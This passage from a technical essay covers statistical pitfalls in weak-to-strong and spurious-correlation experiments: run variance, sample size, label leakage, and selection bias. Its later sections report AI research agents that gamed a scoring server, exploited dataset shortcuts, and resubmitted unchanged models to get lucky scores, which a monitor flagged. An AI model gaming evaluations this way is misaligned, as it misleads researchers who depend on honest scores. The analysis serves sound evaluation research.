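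Some of the variation between runs is test noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) examined repeated training runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where accuracy averaged 94.42% but exceeded 95% in some runs. For models trained to convergence, the scores varied about as much as they would if each run made independent errors on individual images. The higher-scoring models would then be no better on new images of the same kind.

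Testing the same runs on a second set of items can distinguish the two sources. If the runs that do well on the first set also do well on the second, the runs really differ. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) did this for a measure of how reliably a classifier withstands small changes to its input. The correlation between scores on the two test sets was at least 96.6% for models trained on handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for models trained on images of frost on Mars. An experimenter could do the same with two halves of a conflict set.

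If the runs tend to find the same items hard, the variance of their average score is roughly

(variance between runs) / (number of runs) + (variance from test items)

Suppose the true conflict accuracies of different runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the 100 conflict items contribute a standard error of 4 points. A single run then has a total standard error of √(10² + 4²) = 10.8 points. Testing that run on 10,000 conflict items would reduce the error only to 10.0 points, but averaging five runs on the original 100 items would reduce it to √(10²/5 + 4²) = 6.0 points.

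*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports variation across tasks and across training runs separately. It compares an ordinary network with one built to treat rotated scenes alike, on a task of pushing an object into position. An initial comparison used one network of each kind and a paired bootstrap over 48 tasks. The researchers then trained five pairs from scratch. In unfamiliar orientations, the ordinary network's error rose by between 4.5 and 15.2 degrees, depending on the seed, while the other network's error changed by between −3.8 and +0.3 degrees. The ordinary network's error rose more in every pair, but a single pair could not have shown how much the size of the difference varied.

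The paper's interval for the second network's average change, −2.4 to +0.5 degrees, is somewhat too narrow because it uses the usual multiplier of 1.96. With only five runs, the standard deviation is uncertain, so the correct multiplier is 2.78, from the *t* distribution, which gives an interval of −3.0 to +1.1 degrees.

For PGR, the supervisor and ceiling model also vary between runs. If each model's overall accuracy in the running example had a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, and the scores were independent, the standard error of Student A's PGR would rise from 0.057 to 0.085.

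A language model that writes out its answers may answer the same question differently each time, which adds another source of noise. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise but not the noise from the choice of questions. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, asking twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

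### How many conflict items are enough?

Suppose an experimenter wants to tell a student with a true conflict accuracy of 80% from one with 70%. A test of 62 conflict items would give the better student an interval of about ±10 points, which may seem sufficient. But the other student's score is uncertain too, and a real difference should be detected most of the time, not only with a lucky sample. Miller gives a formula for the required number of items, which for one answer per question is

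*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²

Here δ is the true difference and *V* is the variance of the difference between the two students' scores on a single item. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the students' mistakes are unrelated, *V* is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37, so

*n* = 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.1² ≈ 291

If both students answer the same items and their results have a correlation of 0.5, *V* falls to 0.187 and the number of items needed falls to 147. With the running example's 100 conflict items, the chance of detecting the difference is only 38% if the results are uncorrelated and 64% if the correlation is 0.5.

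In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points requires 969 questions, and suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) imply 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727. If conflict accuracy is the measure of interest, the conflict set alone would have to meet whichever requirement is used.

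A random test set needs about 2,910 items to include 291 conflicts if the conflict rate is 10%, and about 29,100 if the rate is 1%. Creating or selecting extra conflict items usually takes less work. Sagawa and colleagues could do this for Waterbirds because they made the images themselves. They couldn't create more examples of the rare groups for MultiNLI, so they moved data out of the training set. They used 50% of the examples for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, whereas the standard split uses about 90% for training.

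These numbers are enough to compare two particular trained students, but comparing two training methods also requires several runs of each. A spread from 5% to 55% over 100 runs, as on HANS, corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. Detecting a 10-point difference between two methods would then take 7.85 × (10² + 10²) / 10², or about 16, runs per method, even with an unlimited supply of conflict items.

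## Tuning a method against the measure

Confidence intervals assume that nobody used the test scores to choose which student to report. Suppose an experimenter trains 20 students, each with a true conflict accuracy of 50%, and tests them on 100 conflict items. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 59%, so an experimenter who reports only that student will seem to have found a better method. The same student would score about 50% on 100 new items.

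Luck is not the only problem, because test scores depend on true labels and these experiments simulate a situation in which nobody has them. If experimenters use the scores to decide when to stop training, which settings to use or which random seed to keep, information from the true labels leaks into the method. The chosen student may well be better, and may stay better on new items, but nobody could have chosen it without the true labels.

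In the running example, suppose that Students A, B and C come from a single method with three different settings. The experimenter could choose between them in several ways:

| Score used to choose | Student A | Student B | Student C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the supervisor's labels | 85% | 70% | 77% | A |
| Accuracy against the truth | 90% | 88% | 91% | C |
| Conflict accuracy | 0% | 80% | 50% | B |

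The first row assumes that B's and C's mistakes on the agreement set are unrelated to the supervisor's. Its score is the only one available without true labels, and it favours the student that copied the cue. Choosing the student by true accuracy instead raises PGR from 0.75 to 0.80 and conflict accuracy from 0% to 50%, with no change to the training method.

### Stopping on true labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how much a student gains when true labels determine when training stops. On the reward modelling task, students much larger than their supervisors often improved and then got worse within a single pass through the data. Keeping the version that scored best against the true test labels typically raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points over the final version and by 10 points over the version that best matched held-out weak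 labels.

These differences are as large as the gains from some training methods in the same paper, so two papers with different stopping rules could report quite different PGRs for the same method. Burns and colleagues call stopping on true labels "cheating" and use it only to show that students overfit to their supervisors' errors. They warn that noise may make the best scores slightly too high.

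The leak raises PGR less for a method that copies fewer errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping on true labels instead of weak ones added 15 points to PGR with ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Stopping points aside, Burns and colleagues checked their students against true labels many times while developing their methods. They held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project, which reduced the risk of choosing methods that suited only the models and tasks they had seen. However, their median PGRs cover all 22 language tasks, including those they used during development.

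### Choosing a probe's layer, sign and seed

Probes involve similar choices, such as which of a language model's many layers to read. In the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's false answers. Picking the layer that scores best on Bob's prompts would use the labels the probe is supposed to do without. The score on Alice's prompts can legitimately be used instead, but for probes trained with labels it did not predict the score on Bob's prompts well.

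Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer at which

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best layer's AUROC − 0.5)

They calculate both AUROCs on the kind of prompt used to train the probe. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the threshold is 0.88, and the rule picks the first layer that reaches it. The rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, but its preference for early layers came partly from seeing how each layer performed on those prompts. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in other models, which makes the rule more credible. A test on models and datasets not used to design the rule would be stronger evidence.

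The sign is a smaller leak, since choosing which end of a probe's direction means "true" takes only one bit of information. In their main test, Mallen and colleagues set the sign with labels for Alice's easy questions, which fits the situation they simulate, where people can check easy answers. In another test, they trained the label-free probes on all the examples, including Bob's hard questions, and used correct labels to set the sign. Even with this help, PGR fell from 0.54 to 0.15 for contrast-consistent search and from 0.54 to 0.36 for a related method.

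Even the one bit used to set a probe's sign can make a useless probe look good. Mallen and colleagues therefore compared their methods with random probes whose signs were set in the same way. If the AUROCs of random probes had an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, reversing every probe below 0.5 would raise the average to about 0.58. Any lead a trained probe has over that average must come from training. Likewise, if an experimenter keeps the best of several layers or restarts, the random probes should get the same number of tries.

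Contrast-consistent search also gives different results from different random starting values. Mallen and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest training loss, which requires no labels. Choosing the most accurate probe would have made an unreliable method look dependable. If each run had a 30% chance of finding a probe that tracks truth, the best of ten would do so 97% of the time. But a low loss doesn't guarantee such a probe either, since Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's requirement equally well.

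### Validation without group labels

Several methods are designed to raise worst-group accuracy without group labels for the training examples. *Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes training a model briefly, collecting the training examples it gets wrong, and giving them more weight when training a second model. The first model's mistakes should include many exceptions to the cue. The experimenter still has to decide how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to give its mistakes.

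The paper compares two ways of making such decisions for its own method and two others. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average accuracy | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
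| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

These methods lose between 14 and 53 points of worst-group accuracy when they are tuned on average accuracy. Ordinary training tuned on the worst group reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, which beat all three methods when they were tuned on average accuracy. The methods therefore depend on group labels for validation, though not for training. The main reason for the drop seems to be that tuning on average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker penalties on large weights.

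Very few group labels are enough to make this difference. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with only 119 validation images from Waterbirds, of which about 13 would be waterbirds on land, but it fell to 76.0% with half as many images. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), however, average group accuracy on the validation set predicted the test result poorly, probably because the set contained so few examples from the rare groups.

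*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* selects every method's final model by worst-group accuracy, including methods that use no group labels in training. This treats the methods equally but doesn't show how they would perform if nobody knew the cue. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) compares results on CelebA without group labels for validation, and many methods that try to infer the groups did worse there than ordinary training.

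Even average accuracy can contain group information. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) points out that the Waterbirds validation set shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water. Building such a set requires background labels, and a model that relies on the background will have low average accuracy on it.

Some selection rules need less information. Yang and colleagues found that choosing models by their accuracy on their worst class (waterbirds or landbirds, for example) worked surprisingly well. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) infers groups that differ in how reliable the cue is and uses them for validation. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that average validation accuracy can be enough if the validation data are representative of the test data.

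These rules rely on correct class labels. In an experiment with biased labels, the validation labels would also come from the supervisor. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* uses validation examples as a reference for weighting the training data. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 82.5% when 30% of the reference labels were wrong at random. Systematic errors could do more harm because they would favour models that share the bias.

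### AI agents that optimised PGR

In all these choices, a person tries a limited number of options. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported an experiment in which AI agents optimised PGR directly, with no limit on the number of attempts. Nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments, and shared their findings and code. The supervisor and student were two small Qwen models. The researchers prepared three tasks with two possible answers per item, each with familiar and unfamiliar test data.

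| Task | Training and familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which chat response people prefer | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Check answers to mathematics problems | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Check solutions to coding problems | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

The agents developed their methods on the chat task. They couldn't see the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server any number of times and get back a PGR each time. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined working time, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had tuned four existing methods, the best of which reached 0.23.

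Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively turned their test set into a validation set. They found that a cap on submissions prevented abuse only when it was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Repeated scoring probably inflated the 0.97 somewhat, but lucky scores alone are unlikely to explain the rise from 0.23.

Results on the other two tasks are better evidence, because the researchers allowed changes only to the methods' settings. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human-tuned baseline's score. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much weaker on coding.

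Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat responses. The method estimates which of the supervisor's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they elicited too little of the model's knowledge, because they tried only one simple way to get its preferences. A single trial can't rule out that the method works at this scale, but its high PGR with small models did not predict this result.

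The agents also exploited the scoring system and shortcuts in the data in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries. On mathematics and coding, some agents scored well without using the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge, so a high PGR no longer meant that the student had learned from a weak supervisor.

These shortcuts also passed the tests on unfamiliar data. A test like this exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new data. The coding test, for example, used harder problems from the same collection, so a pattern in how that collection was built could hold for both the easier and the harder problems.

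### The follow-up study

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, added several safeguards. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection). Each kind had three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark the agents received the score

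(trained model − untrained model) / (1 − untrained model)

This fraction has the same form as PGR, with the untrained model as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling. The agents optimised the geometric mean of these fractions, which the researchers set to zero if any benchmark failed to improve.

For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers also held out a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers then used these benchmarks to choose between the leading methods for further tests, which, as they point out, made the benchmarks a validation set for that choice. Their final check was Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and another rates the responses. They did not use its scores to select anything in this part of the study. In the audit, the chosen methods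 beat the untrained models on almost every kind of misbehaviour and conversation length.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded these methods, but ordinary selection still inflates the results because, as Chen and colleagues note, each winning score is the highest of about 150 noisy ones.

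An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, includes experiments in which the agents optimised only one benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. It closed 69.4% on the held-out benchmark. Someone who checked only the held-out benchmark would have concluded that the method generalised well.

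Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different positions in the agents' ranking. The audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Position in the agents' ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement in the audit came from reaching the middle of the ranking, and further gains on the optimised benchmarks brought little or nothing. This pattern would fit a measure that loses its meaning under heavy optimisation, but Chen and colleagues also suggest that the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. With only four methods for each kind of misbehaviour, they can't tell whether progress stopped or slowed.

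The check for lost abilities was fairly weak. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed because the test had only 200 items and the rule generally rejected only drops of more than 11 to 13 points. The earlier version of the paper said that the methods preserve general capability, and the later version says that they "largely" preserve it.

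### Can PGR measure progress under heavy optimisation?

Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong training because PGR measures whether a method worked, so nobody has to judge how promising the idea sounds. This makes it practical to test hundreds of ideas, including some the researchers expected to fail. They conclude that the main bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

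Someone still has to decide whether a higher score means a better method. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this judgement is hard to check and that people often get it wrong. It also argues that optimising research for human approval concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. The argument concerns whole research programmes and is largely about future systems. The shortcuts in mathematics and coding are a small present-day example of a related problem, because they raised the score and the test on unfamiliar data did not reveal them.

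PGR is therefore better evidence when researchers compare a few methods than when agents search through thousands of submissions. A larger test set would reduce the effect of luck, but it wouldn't correct a measure that rewards the wrong behaviour. In the running example, an agent with unlimited test items from the same mix would still prefer Student A to Student B.

Wen and colleagues recommend developing methods on several domains and datasets, then testing them on entirely new ones. A dataset no longer counts as new once someone has used its scores to make a choice about the method. Test datasets should also come from a different source, so that they are less likely to contain the same shortcuts, and the prompt injection result suggests using more than one. If the experiment has a planted bias, at least one test dataset should contain a different bias, since the developers may have tuned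 the method to the first.

Before scoring anything on the new datasets, the experimenters should fix the stopping rule, the settings, and how they choose layers, signs and seeds, using only labels that the simulated supervisor could provide. They can then score the method once and report the results for every seed. If they also report the result when true labels determine the stopping point, as Burns and colleagues did, readers can see how much access to those labels would have improved the score.
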